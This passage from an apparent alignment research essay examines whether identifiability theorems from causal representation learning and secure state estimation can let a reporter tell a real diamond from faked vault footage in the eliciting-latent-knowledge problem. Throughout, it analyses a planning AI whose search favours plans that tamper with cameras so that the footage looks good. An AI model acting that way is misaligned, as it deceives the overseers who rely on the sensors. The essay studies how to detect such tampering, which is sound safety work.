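| Varıcı and colleagues, 2024 | Smooth | Any | Baseline and two different perfect ones per variable | Targets and pairing both unknown | Variables up to order and rescaling; graph |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Smooth | Any with invertible mechanisms | Before-and-after pairs covering a perfect intervention on every variable | Targets unknown | Variables up to order and rescaling; graph |

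"Rescaling", unlike "scale", may be nonlinear. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot narrow the result further without more direct supervision. A recovered variable therefore has no units and no name. However, the strength of each causal influence, measured by how much cutting the arrow would change the joint distribution, is the same in every equivalent solution. In the vault, someone who already knew which variable was which could learn the strength of an arrow from tampering to theft.

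Softer interventions recover less. With linear hidden variables, they reveal which variables are upstream of which, but not the variables themselves or the full graph. With nonlinear hidden variables and linear mixing, however, Varici and colleagues find that one soft intervention per variable recovers the graph, though some variables stay partly mixed with others.

The theorems also differ in which interventions they can use. Ahuja and colleagues need a dataset in which one hidden variable has the same value throughout, such as footage with the diamond bolted to its pedestal. Buchholz and colleagues have to exclude such interventions and need the variable to keep varying at random. They allow mixing functions much more flexible than polynomials, and they give a counterexample in which holding variables constant leaves too much freedom to identify the hidden variables.

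The theorem by Ahuja and colleagues has an advantage for a question about one variable because it works one variable at a time. The polynomial assumption first reduces the ambiguity to a linear mixture plus a constant. For example, if a recovered variable were of degree two in the true one, its square would be of degree four, which a decoder of degree two could not accommodate. The method then looks for a recovered coordinate that is constant throughout the bolted-diamond footage. That coordinate must be the diamond's position alone, because any share of the lighting or the camera's angle would make it vary when they did. Showing this requires no intervention on the lighting or the camera.

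Ahuja and colleagues add that the special dataset need not come from an experiment, since one can select clips in which the variable happens to have a fixed value. In the vault, people could select from the easy clips, which they can label. But if they select by looking at the footage, they hold fixed the diamond's apparent position, which holds W fixed only if none of the selected clips involves tampering.

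Brehmer and colleagues use before-and-after pairs in which everything random stays the same except the variable that the intervention resampled. With two hidden variables, a pair has four hidden coordinates. Pairs from interventions on W lie on one three-dimensional surface in that four-dimensional space, and pairs from interventions on T lie on another, so the pairs can be grouped by target without labels. A video of someone handling objects may approximate such data, but in a vault, the robber, the light and the camera's noise would all have to stay the same while the diamond moved.

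### How the linear proof works

The proof by Squires and colleagues uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix. Precision matrices are easier to read as sums of squares. Take the two sensors again, but let the bias now depend on the diamond, with $B = W + N$ and $N$ again noise of variance 1. Then $S_1 = 2W + N$ and $S_2 = W$, and the precision matrix of the baseline data corresponds to the expression

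$$Q_0 = (S_1 - 2S_2)^2 + S_2^2.$$

Each hidden variable has one square, which contains the formula for computing that variable's noise from the readings. One square contains $N = S_1 - 2S_2$, and the other contains W itself, because W has no causes. An intervention on one variable changes only one of the squares.

Raising the variance of W to 4 turns $S_2^2$ into $S_2^2/4$. The difference from the baseline is $-\tfrac34 S_2^2$, a single square, and it contains the recipe for W. A perfect intervention on B that gives it variance 1 produces

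$$Q_B = (S_1 - S_2)^2 + S_2^2, \qquad Q_B - Q_0 = (S_1 - S_2)^2 - (S_1 - 2S_2)^2.$$

This difference contains two squares, one from the new mechanism and one from the old, because the intervention cut B off from its cause. The number of squares is the rank of the difference, so computing the rank shows which interventions hit a variable with no causes.

The method starts with such a variable, removes its direction from the other differences, and looks for a difference that now has only one direction left. That difference belongs to a variable whose causes have all been handled. Repeating the step puts the hidden variables in causal order. To get the recipe for B, the method then completes the square in $S_1$, which rewrites $Q_B = S_1^2 - 2S_1S_2 + 2S_2^2$ as $(S_1 - S_2)^2 + S_2^2$. The first square gives the correct recipe, $B = S_1 - S_2$.

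The last step requires a perfect intervention. After a soft intervention, B would still depend on W to some unknown extent $c$. Completing the square would then give $S_1 - (1+c)S_2$, and we could not tell from the data how much of that came from the bias and how much from its dependence on the diamond.

### How the nonparametric proof works

The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues compares probability densities, because precision matrices don't help when the mixing function can bend and stretch the hidden variables arbitrarily. If W may influence B, a clip $x$ produced by hidden values $w$ and $b$ has density $p_1(w)\,p_2(b \mid w)$ multiplied by a factor that accounts for how the mixing function stretches space around that point.

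Now let a guard choose the position of the diamond at random from a new distribution $\tilde p_1$. The mixing function is the same as before, so the stretching factor is too, and it cancels when we divide the new density of the clip by the old one:

$$\frac{p_X^{\text{guard}}(x)}{p_X^{\text{baseline}}(x)} = \frac{\tilde p_1(w)\,p_2(b \mid w)}{p_1(w)\,p_2(b \mid w)} = \frac{\tilde p_1(w)}{p_1(w)}.$$

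The unchanged mechanism also cancels, leaving a number that depends only on where the diamond is and that one can in principle estimate from footage alone.

Suppose a rival representation with variables $w'$ and $b'$ fits the same data and also explains the guard's dataset by a change to its first variable. By the same reasoning, the ratio depends only on $w'$, so it stays the same when $b'$ varies and $w'$ is held fixed. If the ratio always rises or always falls with $w$, then $w$ must also stay the same. So the true position of the diamond is a function of $w'$ alone. A further argument, which uses the perfect intervention on B, proves the corresponding result for the other variable.

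With normal distributions the ratio is easy to compute. If the guard shifts the mean of W from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, the ratio is $e^{\,w - 1/2}$, which always rises with $w$. If he raises the variance to 4 instead, the ratio is $\tfrac12 e^{3w^2/8}$, which is flat at $w = 0$ and so breaks the strict version of the condition. (Varıcı and colleagues, in their 2024 theorem, allow exceptions at isolated points like this one.)

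The argument is harder when the guard's dataset corresponds to a change in the rival's other variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out for two hidden variables with a "genericity" condition, which excludes coincidental matches between the old and new mechanisms. For more variables, they require two perfect interventions on each. If B depends on W, comparing one intervention on B with the baseline gives $\tilde p_2(b)/p_2(b \mid w)$, which still depends on the diamond, so they compare two interventions on B to get a ratio that depends only on $b$.

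All of this assumes that the analyst knows the densities exactly, but real footage supplies only samples. Varıcı and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated data with five hidden variables and five observed ones. When they supplied the exact slopes of the log densities, the error was 3% of the size of the true variables. With slopes estimated from samples, the error was 119%, which is worse than the 100% error from guessing zero for every variable. They used only 100 samples for each simulated system, so the comparison exaggerates the problem.

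Buchholz and colleagues train a network to distinguish baseline samples from intervened ones instead of estimating densities directly. This works because the optimal classifier's log odds equal the log of the density ratio. In simulations with five hidden variables and 100 observed ones, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.99, compared with 0.59 for a standard generative model. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how often real data would satisfy them.

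Not knowing the targets can also require a lot of computation. When nobody knows which interventions share a target, the algorithm by Varıcı and colleagues tries every way of pairing them, up to 40,320 pairings for eight hidden variables. Their experiments used known pairs.

### Whether causality is doing the work

Both proofs rely on something that stays the same between datasets. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that this is true of the field in general. They show that 31 existing identifiability results follow from one theorem about invariances, and that the invariances need not be causal.

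Their theorem starts from groups of observations that share a property of some hidden variables. In before-and-after pairs, the shared property is the exact value of every variable that the intervention did not affect. In data from several environments, it is the distribution of a variable. The analyst then looks for an encoder, a function from observations to recovered variables, that keeps all the information about the invariant variables and represents them in a part of its output that shows the same invariance. Such an encoder recovers the invariant variables as a block, separate from everything else but possibly mixed with one another. If each variable has its own invariance, each is recovered separately.

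This works only if the invariance fails whenever the block contains information about anything else. Suppose the diamond stays locked in place while technicians move the camera between clips. W is the same in every clip of a group but the camera's angle is not, so an encoder whose "diamond" output contained some of the angle would give different values within the group. If the camera stayed still, a mixture of diamond and angle would be as constant as the diamond alone.

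No step in the guard's procedure has to be an intervention in the technical sense. Yao and colleagues report a simulation in which methods designed for interventional data needed only the right invariance between distributions, whether or not a valid causal intervention could have produced it. Causal assumptions are still necessary to determine the graph, which shows whether tampering causes theft or the reverse. A reporter that only has to give the diamond's location may not need the graph.

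This makes the requirements lighter in one way, but the theorem assumes that the analyst knows which observations share an invariance, and that knowledge is the supervision. In the vault, somebody has to know that two clips have the diamond in the same place, or that two months of footage have the same distribution of diamond positions, and the guard knows this because he holds the key. Someone who grouped clips by how they look would be grouping them by sensor evidence, and the encoder could satisfy both requirements by recovering that evidence instead of the diamond's position.

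Variables that no invariance covers generally cannot be recovered. Yao and colleagues prove an exception, but it requires an encoder that loses no information and uncovered variables that are independent of the covered ones. So a good set of invariances for W would not automatically recover T as well. If robbers prefer vaults with broken cameras, W and T are dependent and the exception does not apply.

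The paper also mentions a real case that raises concerns about applying these methods to a vault. Cadei and colleagues (2024) collected data from ecology experiments to estimate the effects of treatments from high-dimensional observations. They had several views of the same scenes and could perform some interventions, but the existing methods for multiple views and for interventions did not directly apply because their assumptions did not match the data. Yao and colleagues improved the estimates by choosing invariances that suited the problem, but they needed knowledge of the experiment to choose them.

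### What to check in a vault

All the theorems in the table need an injective mixing function, which a vault with a perfect fake screen does not have.

The theorems also require enough separate interventions, in most cases at least one on every hidden variable. A vault has many more hidden variables than W and T, such as the lighting, the guards, the robber's position and the state of each lock. With 20 hidden variables, the theorems that require two interventions per variable would need 40 interventional datasets. Fewer may be enough when only W matters, as the theorem by Ahuja and colleagues suggests, but only if the mixing function is a polynomial or close to one.

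The guard who places the diamond at random performs a perfect intervention on W. For a perfect intervention on T, a technician would have to tamper with the camera at random, regardless of whether the diamond is there. The AI system's own actions are a poor substitute because a single action may both move the diamond and disturb the camera. Such an action violates the requirement that each dataset have only one intervention target, although some results from 2026 allow joint interventions if other conditions hold.

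The nonparametric theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes full support, meaning that every combination of hidden values is possible in every environment. The hidden variables must therefore be continuous. W does not fit if it represents only whether the diamond is in the vault, because it then has two possible values, but the diamond's distance from its pedestal might fit.

Separate theorems cover hidden variables that take a few discrete values. Squires and colleagues describe one, by Kivva and colleagues (2021), that requires any two hidden variables to affect different sets of observations. In a vault with one camera, the diamond's position and the camera's condition may well affect the same pixels. Several cameras would help if each had its own faults.

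Full support is a demanding assumption, even with continuous variables. Footage from a period without tampering contains only one value of T. Footage from a period when a technician tampered at random contains only the kinds of tampering the technician could think of and carry out. The search over action sequences may find a plan that alters the camera in some other way, and a theorem about the training distributions does not determine what values the recovered variables would take on the resulting footage.

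## Whether the data determine the world state

To recover hidden variables from footage, a method has to invert the mixing function, which maps situations to the footage they produce. Von Kügelgen and colleagues aim to learn this inverse together with the causal graph. If tampering is perfect, the mixing function has no inverse, because different situations can produce the same footage.

### Two situations behind one picture

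Write $g$ for the mixing function and let $x$ be footage of a diamond on its pedestal. If someone fakes the footage perfectly, then

$$g(W=1,\,T=0) \;=\; x \;=\; g(W=0,\,T=1).$$

A reporter whose only input is the footage $x$ computes some function $r(x)$, so it gives the same answer in both situations and is wrong in one of them. More footage does not help, and neither do interventions, because they change how often each situation occurs but not the footage it produces. Since both situations produce the same footage, the mixing function is not injective, and none of the earlier identifiability theorems applies here.

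Higher resolution doesn't help either. A perfect fake gives every pixel the same value as the real thing would, so the mapping from hidden variables to pixels has no inverse, even if the camera has eight million pixels and there are far fewer hidden variables.

An imperfect fake makes the mixing injective again, even if it differs only slightly from the real scene. Suppose the fake picture is brighter than the real scene by a thousandth of the random noise in one frame. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat observations as an exact, noiseless function of the hidden variables, so under their theorem's assumptions this fake is as easy to detect as an obvious one. In practice, frames are noisy, and averaging $N$ of them divides the noise by $\sqrt N$, so it would take about a million frames, or more than nine hours of video at 30 frames per second, just to bring the noise down to the size of the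 difference.

The training footage might also contain only imperfect fakes. The mixing function is then injective over the situations in training, and a method might learn to separate W from T in all of them. If the search over plans later finds a perfect fake, its footage will be identical to real footage, so the encoder will return "diamond present, camera working". A reporter built on that encoder would give the human simulator's answer, even though the theorem held for the training footage.

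### A direction that no sensor shows

In the earlier two-sensor example, W was recoverable because the second sensor was always honest. Now give the second sensor a bias of its own:

$$S_1 = W + B_1, \qquad S_2 = W + B_2.$$

If $W$ goes up by 1 and the biases $B_1$ and $B_2$ each go down by 1, neither reading changes. Readings of (1, 1) could therefore come from a diamond one unit off its pedestal and two unbiased sensors, or from a diamond on its pedestal and two sensors that each read 1 too high.

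Interventions still reveal how the sensors work. Suppose the three hidden variables are independent with variance 1, and we collect three more datasets, raising the variance of one variable to 4 in each. The covariance matrix of the readings changes by

$$3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 3\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

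for W, $B_1$ and $B_2$ respectively. As before, each difference gives one column of the mixing matrix up to scale. The data thus determine the columns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they do not determine W on any particular clip, because a matrix with two rows and three columns has no inverse. We can know exactly how tampering would move each sensor and still not know whether it happened.

We can only estimate W. If the hidden variables are normal, the best estimate is $(S_1+S_2)/3$, with error variance 1/3. With $k$ such sensors, the error variance is $1/(k+1)$, so a hundred sensors with independent faults would locate the diamond quite well. This calculation assumes that the sensors drift independently, so it doesn't apply to a plan that shifts all of them together. If the sensors share a single bias $B$ of variance 1, even infinitely many of them reveal only $W+B$, and the error variance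 is 1/2.

Adding sensors does not remove the invisible direction. If each of $k$ sensors can have its own error, there are $k+1$ hidden variables and only $k$ readings, and shifting the hidden variables by $(1, -1, \dots, -1)$ still leaves every reading unchanged. Some assumption has to rule out that shift.

### Limiting how many sensors tampering can reach

Control engineers make such an assumption for systems like power grids and water networks. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes that an attacker can add any error to the readings of up to $m$ sensors. Which sensors are attacked is unknown but doesn't change over time.

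Suppose $k$ sensors all measure W directly and without noise. If two explanations of the same readings give different values of W, they must also disagree about the bias of every sensor. Each explanation has at most $m$ nonzero biases, so together they can disagree about at most $2m$. Two such explanations are therefore possible only if $k \le 2m$. With

$$k \ge 2m+1$$

sensors, the readings determine W.

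For example, suppose three sensors read 4, 0 and 0. Either the diamond is at 0 and the first sensor is wrong, or it is at 4 and the other two are wrong. If tampering can reach only one sensor, the diamond must be at 0. With only two sensors, reading 4 and 0, we would know one was wrong but not which. Detecting a wrong reading takes only one untampered sensor, so $k \ge m+1$ is enough. An owner willing to reject every plan on which the sensors disagree therefore needs fewer sensors than one who must know where the diamond is.

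Fawzi and colleagues prove a more general condition for a state with several components that changes by known linear rules. Errors from $m$ attacked sensors can be corrected if and only if every difference between two starting states eventually shows up in more than $2m$ sensors. More rounds of readings can help, because a difference that one sensor misses now may reach it later, but with $n$ components, rounds after the first $n$ don't help. The number of attacked sensors that can be corrected for is always less than half the total.

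The requirement rises if a single sensor isn't enough to determine the state. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) use a condition that amounts to $k \ge 2m+\theta$, where $\theta$ is the smallest number such that any $\theta$ honest sensors determine the state. If it takes three cameras to determine the diamond's position, protection against two altered cameras takes seven cameras in total. They add that the condition for the noiseless case extends to nonlinear systems, which is useful because cameras are nonlinear.

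Noise makes even unaltered sensors disagree slightly, so a simple majority vote fails. Mishra and colleagues instead try every set of $k-m$ sensors. For each set they run a Kalman filter, a standard way to track a changing state from noisy readings, and check whether every sensor in the set stays as close to the filter's estimate as ordinary noise would allow. A set that passes may still contain altered sensors, but it always contains enough unaltered ones to keep the estimate near the truth. Over a long period, the average squared error is almost certainly no worse than the error from the least informative set of $k-m$ unaltered sensors. No method can guarantee better, since the attacker could make $m$ sensors output zero. The search soon requires a lot of computation, since 21 sensors with 10 altered give 352,716 sets to try.

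It is hard to justify any value of $m$ in the vault. The search favours plans that make all the rated footage look good, so a plan gains very little by altering only a minority of the cameras. Counting the devices that were tampered with can also mislead, because a replica on the pedestal fools every camera without touching any of them, and so counts as an attack on all $k$ sensors. In the code example from Roger and colleagues, all three measurements were positive after the diamond was gone, but three sensors can correct for only one false reading. Using sensors that rely on different physics, such as a camera and a scale, would make it harder for one trick to fool a majority of them.

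The earlier identifiability theorems would not apply even if a limit on tampering were justified. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require full support, which includes cases where every sensor is biased at once, and the limit rules out those cases. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the engineer already knows what each sensor measures and how the state evolves, which causal representation learning is supposed to discover. Combining the two approaches would therefore require a new proof.

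### Using the predictor's internal state instead

Another option is to use the predictor's activations $z$, the numbers its network computes internally, as the observations, along with the planned actions. A plan that guards the diamond and a plan that puts up a perfect fake may have the same predicted footage, but the predictor may compute that footage differently in each case. The two cases could then be distinguished from $z$.

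The predictor computes $z$ from the earlier footage and the planned actions, so $z$ can't contain information about the diamond that those inputs lack. If a robber tosses a coin behind the screen to decide whether to take the diamond, and nothing in the inputs predicts the toss, $z$ can at best represent a probability of one half that the diamond is taken. The advantage of activations is that the predictor may have computed consequences of a plan that people can't work out.

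ARC's argument that the predictor must represent a blocked camera is plausible for T but weaker for W. Once a perfect fake is in place, the diamond has no effect on the footage, so a predictor scored on footage can stop tracking the diamond without scoring worse. It must still represent that the camera will show a recording, but it may not need to represent whether the diamond is there.

The two biased sensors show when a predictor would need to estimate $W$. If the diamond and the biases stay the same, the next readings will equal the last ones, so a predictor that stores only $W+B_1$ and $W+B_2$ can forecast them perfectly without estimating $W$. But suppose some plans recalibrate the first sensor, which sets $B_1$ to 0. Its next reading will then be $W$ itself, so a good forecast requires an estimate of $W$, which is 2/3 after readings of (1, 1). In the vault, the corresponding plans would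 take down the screen or send a robot arm to pick up the diamond.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents that see only part of their environment. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given event will occur in the observations that result from a given sequence of actions. Suppose the event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another. An agent whose memory treats the two histories as the same must bet the same way after both, and on average it falls at least 44% short of the best achievable success rate. If only one in a thousand scored cases is like this, the overall shortfall is about 0.044%, so the agent's score proves that it distinguishes the histories only if its overall shortfall is below that figure.

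The result gives no reason to expect the agent to distinguish histories that no test separates. Nayebi points out that environments with different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour, so low regret (a small shortfall from the best possible performance) is not enough by itself to recover those dynamics. With partial observation, one can instead recover the probabilities of future observations under different actions. Yes-or-no bets are not enough for this, because they show only whether the agent should consider an event more likely than not. The probabilities can be recovered when the agent also has to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds.

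For the vault, this means that if no plan ever disturbs the screen, no test on footage can show whether the diamond is behind it. Training would have to include plans that tamper with the camera and later undo the tampering, often enough for the resulting forecasts to affect the score. Even then, the predictor might estimate W only on plans that end with the screen coming down.

### Whether robust performance requires a causal model

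Another argument that the predictor must represent W is based on robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs near-optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

They consider local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as shifting the diamond a metre to the left or fixing the camera's state at "blocked". They also consider mixtures, which apply different local interventions with chosen probabilities. They can recover the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the agent's score from the agent's optimal decision under every mixture.

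The proof relies on finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether the footage will show a diamond, and that under some intervention on the lock it will do so with an unknown probability $p > 1/2$. We apply that intervention with probability $r$ and otherwise force the footage to show an empty pedestal. The diamond then appears with probability $rp$, so betting on it is the better choice when $rp > 1/2$. If the agent switches its bet at $r = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the rest of the model.

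A footage predictor meets some of the theorem's conditions but not obviously all of them:

| Condition | Footage predictor |
|---|---|
| The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score | Met if forecasts are only graded, but not once they are used to choose plans |
| Some change in the environment changes the best decision | Met |
| The agent is near-optimal under all mixtures of local interventions on all environment variables | Doubtful, since training covers few of them |
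| The agent knows which change has occurred | Partly met, since it sees the planned actions but not what a robber does |
| The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions | Probably met |

Richens and Everitt also show that if the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

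The condition about interventions is the hardest to meet because it covers cases in which someone sets the diamond's position and the camera's condition separately, and ordinary training footage has few of these. Good forecasts on perfectly faked clips are no evidence about W, because the right forecast is the same whether or not the diamond is there.

Friedl and colleagues' example of a jammed anemometer shows that the best answer depends on what it is scored against. Once a robustly capable agent learns of the jam, it stops answering "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is, because its answers are checked against a different weather station. If they were checked against the jammed instrument's own readings, the best answer would still be "no wind". Similarly, when someone has tampered with a camera, a predictor scored on its footage does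 best by predicting what the camera records, even where that differs from the actual scene.

If the predictor did meet every condition, it would have to encode how actions affect the diamond, because the footage depends on the diamond under interventions that keep the camera accurate. But the theorem recovers this information from the agent's choices across many environments, and doesn't show that the activations on one particular clip contain the value of W. A predictor could encode the fact that thieves take unguarded diamonds and still not apply it to a clip whose footage will be fake anyway.

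Using the theorem for this purpose is also somewhat circular. Richens and Everitt caution that training on a simple reward need not produce a causal model. If the training data do not determine the model, the agent cannot learn it, so it cannot be robust in the required sense. To infer a causal model from robustness, we would first need evidence that the predictor is robust, but whether the data allow such robustness is part of what we are trying to find out.

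Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Friedl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ successive steps, and its success rate is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ of any transition between states with an error of at most

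$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 1/2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, that is about 0.105. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The length of the goals matters, because an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without learning anything about the transition probabilities.

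That theorem assumes the agent observes the full state of its environment, so in the vault it would already see whether the diamond was there. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about hidden variables. They also note that knowing all the transition probabilities does not generally determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, such as the diamond's position and the picture of it. Nayebi's theorems allow a partial view and require good performance only on average instead of on every goal, but they recover only predictions about observations.

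All of these results recover a model from what an agent does, without looking at its activations. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for anything such as planning. That is not enough for a reporter, which has to read the state of the diamond from $z$ on the clip in question.

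## Whether tampering and real change vary independently

Most of the identifiability theorems assume datasets that differ in one mechanism at a time. For the vault, only the diamond's fate would have to change in some datasets, and only the camera's condition in others. If every change affects both, several answers may fit the data equally well, even when no two situations look exactly alike.

### Five kinds of change

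A variable's mechanism is the rule, usually partly random, by which it responds to its causes. In the definition that von Kügelgen and colleagues use, an intervention gives a variable a new rule, which can depend on the variable's old causes but not on new ones. On that basis, five changes in the vault look like this:

| Change | Mechanism that changes | Perfect or soft | One at a time? |
|---|---|---|---|
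| Someone moves the diamond and leaves the camera alone | W | Perfect if the new position ignores W's usual causes, otherwise soft | Yes |
| Someone replaces the feed and leaves the diamond alone | T | Perfect if the timing ignores T's usual causes, otherwise soft | Yes |
| A weak AI system tampers in plain view | T, and usually W | Soft | Rarely |
| A thief takes the diamond and plays a fake feed | W and T | Soft, often with a new link between them | No |
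| A planner picks a whole action sequence | The choice of actions, which affects W and T | Neither, since W and T respond to actions as before | No |

How to classify a replaced feed depends on which variables are treated as hidden. If the hidden variables are W and T, replacing the feed sets T. If S is also hidden, the replacement could count as a perfect intervention on S, because S no longer depends on W.

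The weak system operates the whole vault, so its footage differs from the baseline both in how well it guards the diamond and in how it treats the camera. Its tampering T may also depend on the world state W, for example if it covers the camera only after losing the diamond. Comparing runs of the same system with and without access to the camera would come closer to changing T alone.

Theft with a fake feed may not be an intervention in this sense. If the baseline graph has no arrow between W and T, a thief who plays the feed because he has taken the diamond makes W a new cause of T. One could add a hidden variable for the robber's presence, with arrows into both W and T. A wave of burglaries would then change only the robber variable's mechanism, but the single-target theorems would still require interventions on W and on T.

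The planner also creates a dependence between W and T, because it selects plans by their footage. Suppose its candidate plans lead to the four outcomes in the earlier vault example, with the diamond gone in 10% of cases and the camera altered in 5%, independently. The search discards every plan whose footage shows an empty pedestal, which removes every case where the diamond is gone and the camera is unaltered. Among the remaining plans, the camera is altered in 100% of the cases where the diamond is gone and in 5% of the cases where it is present.

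Tampering and real change may still occur in every combination even if they share a cause. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proves that variables that depend on each other only through a common cause can take every combination of their values if no value of the common cause rules out any value of the variables. Plans that sometimes fail would meet this condition, but a plan that reliably removes the diamond and fakes the feed would not.

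*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) studies image sequences in which actions intervene on hidden variables. It allows an unobserved factor to influence several interventions at once, so interventions on W and T could be correlated, as they would be if one plan produced both. But it proves that, for some causal graphs, no method can separate two variables that are always intervened on together or never intervened on at all. Its example is a ball moving in two dimensions with normally distributed coordinates, which leaves the rotation undetermined, as in the two-sensor example.

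Using their method for a planner would also require information about which variables each action intervened on, and an owner who doesn't understand a plan can't provide that. The method recovers only the part of a variable that the interventions change, so if technicians only ever tilt the camera, it would learn the camera's angle and leave other kinds of tampering in a group of unassigned variables.

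### What a joint change costs

The two sensors from earlier, $S_1 = W + B$ and $S_2 = W$, show the cost in numbers. W and B are independent and normal with variance 1. Raising one variance at a time revealed how each variable affects the sensors. Now raise both to 4 in the same dataset:

$$\Sigma_{WB} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = 4\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 4\,\Sigma_0.$$

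The new dataset is the old one on a larger scale. The rotated hidden variables $(W+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(W-B)/\sqrt2$ also go from variance 1 to variance 4 and stay independent, and the same is true of every other rotation. When only W changed, the rotated model had to acquire a correlation of 0.6 to fit the data. It now fits without any such adjustment. (The tie depends on both variables being normal.)

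A joint change does much less harm if the two variances rise by different factors. Let W go to variance 4 and B to variance 9, so that the covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 13 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since the baseline, the variance of $S_2$ has grown by a factor of 4, that of $S_1 - S_2$ by a factor of 9, and that of every other weighted combination of the two readings by a factor in between. The two extremes are W and B. The rotated model would fit only if its hidden variables had a correlation of about −0.38, so the assumption that they stay independent rules it out.

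A thief who hides his theft violates that assumption. Suppose he moves the diamond so that W has variance 4, and sets the first sensor's bias to $B = -W + N$, where $N$ is noise of variance 1. The first sensor then reads $N$ and shows nothing about the diamond, while the second still reads W. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the same search for extremes returns approximately $B - 0.88W$ and $B + 1.13W$. Both mix the diamond's position with the sensor's fault, even though one of the two sensors was honest throughout.

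In the binary vault, the extreme case is tampering that occurs exactly when the diamond is gone:

| Diamond | Camera | Share of cases | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Working | 90% | Diamond |
| Gone | Altered | 10% | Diamond |

In this dataset, "the diamond is present" and "nobody has tampered" always have the same truth value. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (2021) points out that, without further assumptions, a single hidden variable whose values are pairs can always replace two hidden variables. Here, two of the four pairs never occur, so one yes-or-no variable is enough to represent both.

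That variable is still different from S, because the footage shows a diamond in every case. Labels that follow W would therefore rule out the human simulator, which is wrong on 10% of the cases. They would leave four possible reporters, which answer "yes" if

- the diamond is there;
- nobody has tampered;
- both are true;
- at least one is true.

This ambiguity may matter little to an owner who only wants to reject bad plans. Suppose the owner accepts a plan only when the footage shows a diamond and the reporter answers "yes". With any of the four reporters, the owner rejects every plan that loses the diamond, because an open theft leaves an empty pedestal on camera and a concealed theft gets a "no". With two of the reporters, the owner also rejects harmless plans that alter the camera but leave the diamond in place. Catching every concealed theft depends on having correct labels for such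 thefts in training, and on later tampering being similar enough to the training examples for the reporter to detect it.

Perfect correlation also limits a related idea in alignment research. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs elsewhere. A proposal from around 2023 would use causal representation learning to prevent this by building more robust representations of human preferences. The system could ask for human demonstrations in settings designed to separate strongly correlated features. According to the proposal, no method can disentangle perfectly correlated features, but a small amount of data might be enough to adapt the model once a new environment breaks the correlation.

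That is plausible for the vault, where a few correctly labelled clips of tampering with the diamond in place would rule out two of the four reporters. Timing is more of a problem, because if the correlation first breaks when a search finds a new kind of plan, the owner may act on the wrong answer before anyone collects the extra data.

### Sensors without noise

So far S has been a product of the hidden variables. One could instead include S among the hidden variables and try to recover both the world state and the sensor evidence.

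A noiseless sensor makes this impossible under the usual assumptions. If $S = W + B$ exactly, then $W=0$, $B=0$, $S=5$ cannot happen. The possible combinations lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, so the three variables have no joint density. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) assumes a density that is smooth and positive everywhere, and Ng and colleagues also assume full support. The binary vault has the same problem because W and T determine S, so four of the eight combinations have probability zero. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, which covers discrete hidden variables, excludes such cases by assumption.

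Adding noise restores full support, because if $S = W + B + N$ and $N$ is normal, every combination has positive density, however small the noise. But if $N$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, the combination above lies 500 standard deviations from what the sensor should read, and no real dataset would contain anything like it. A theorem about exact distributions would apply, but the samples available to an algorithm would show almost no variation in $S$ with $W$ and $B$ held fixed.

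A direct intervention on S helps more. A technician could write random readings into the record, regardless of what happens to the diamond or the sensor. In that dataset, S is independent of W and B, and takes every value alongside every combination of them that occurs. The dataset therefore shows the effect of changing the sensor evidence alone. However, Ng and colleagues assume full support in every environment, so adding one such dataset does not satisfy their assumption if the baseline is noiseless.

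Neither remedy makes the mixing function injective if the footage is the only observation. It usually seems simpler to leave S out of the hidden variables and read it from the observations.

### Theorems that allow joint changes

Some newer theorems drop the requirement of one target per dataset. They allow theft with concealment as one environment, but it can't be the only way W and T change.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, March 2026) shows that the number of environments can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. Researchers don't have to know the intervention targets or design them carefully. The result assumes that the mixing and the causal relations are linear, and that an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and removes its noise, so the variable stays constant throughout the dataset.

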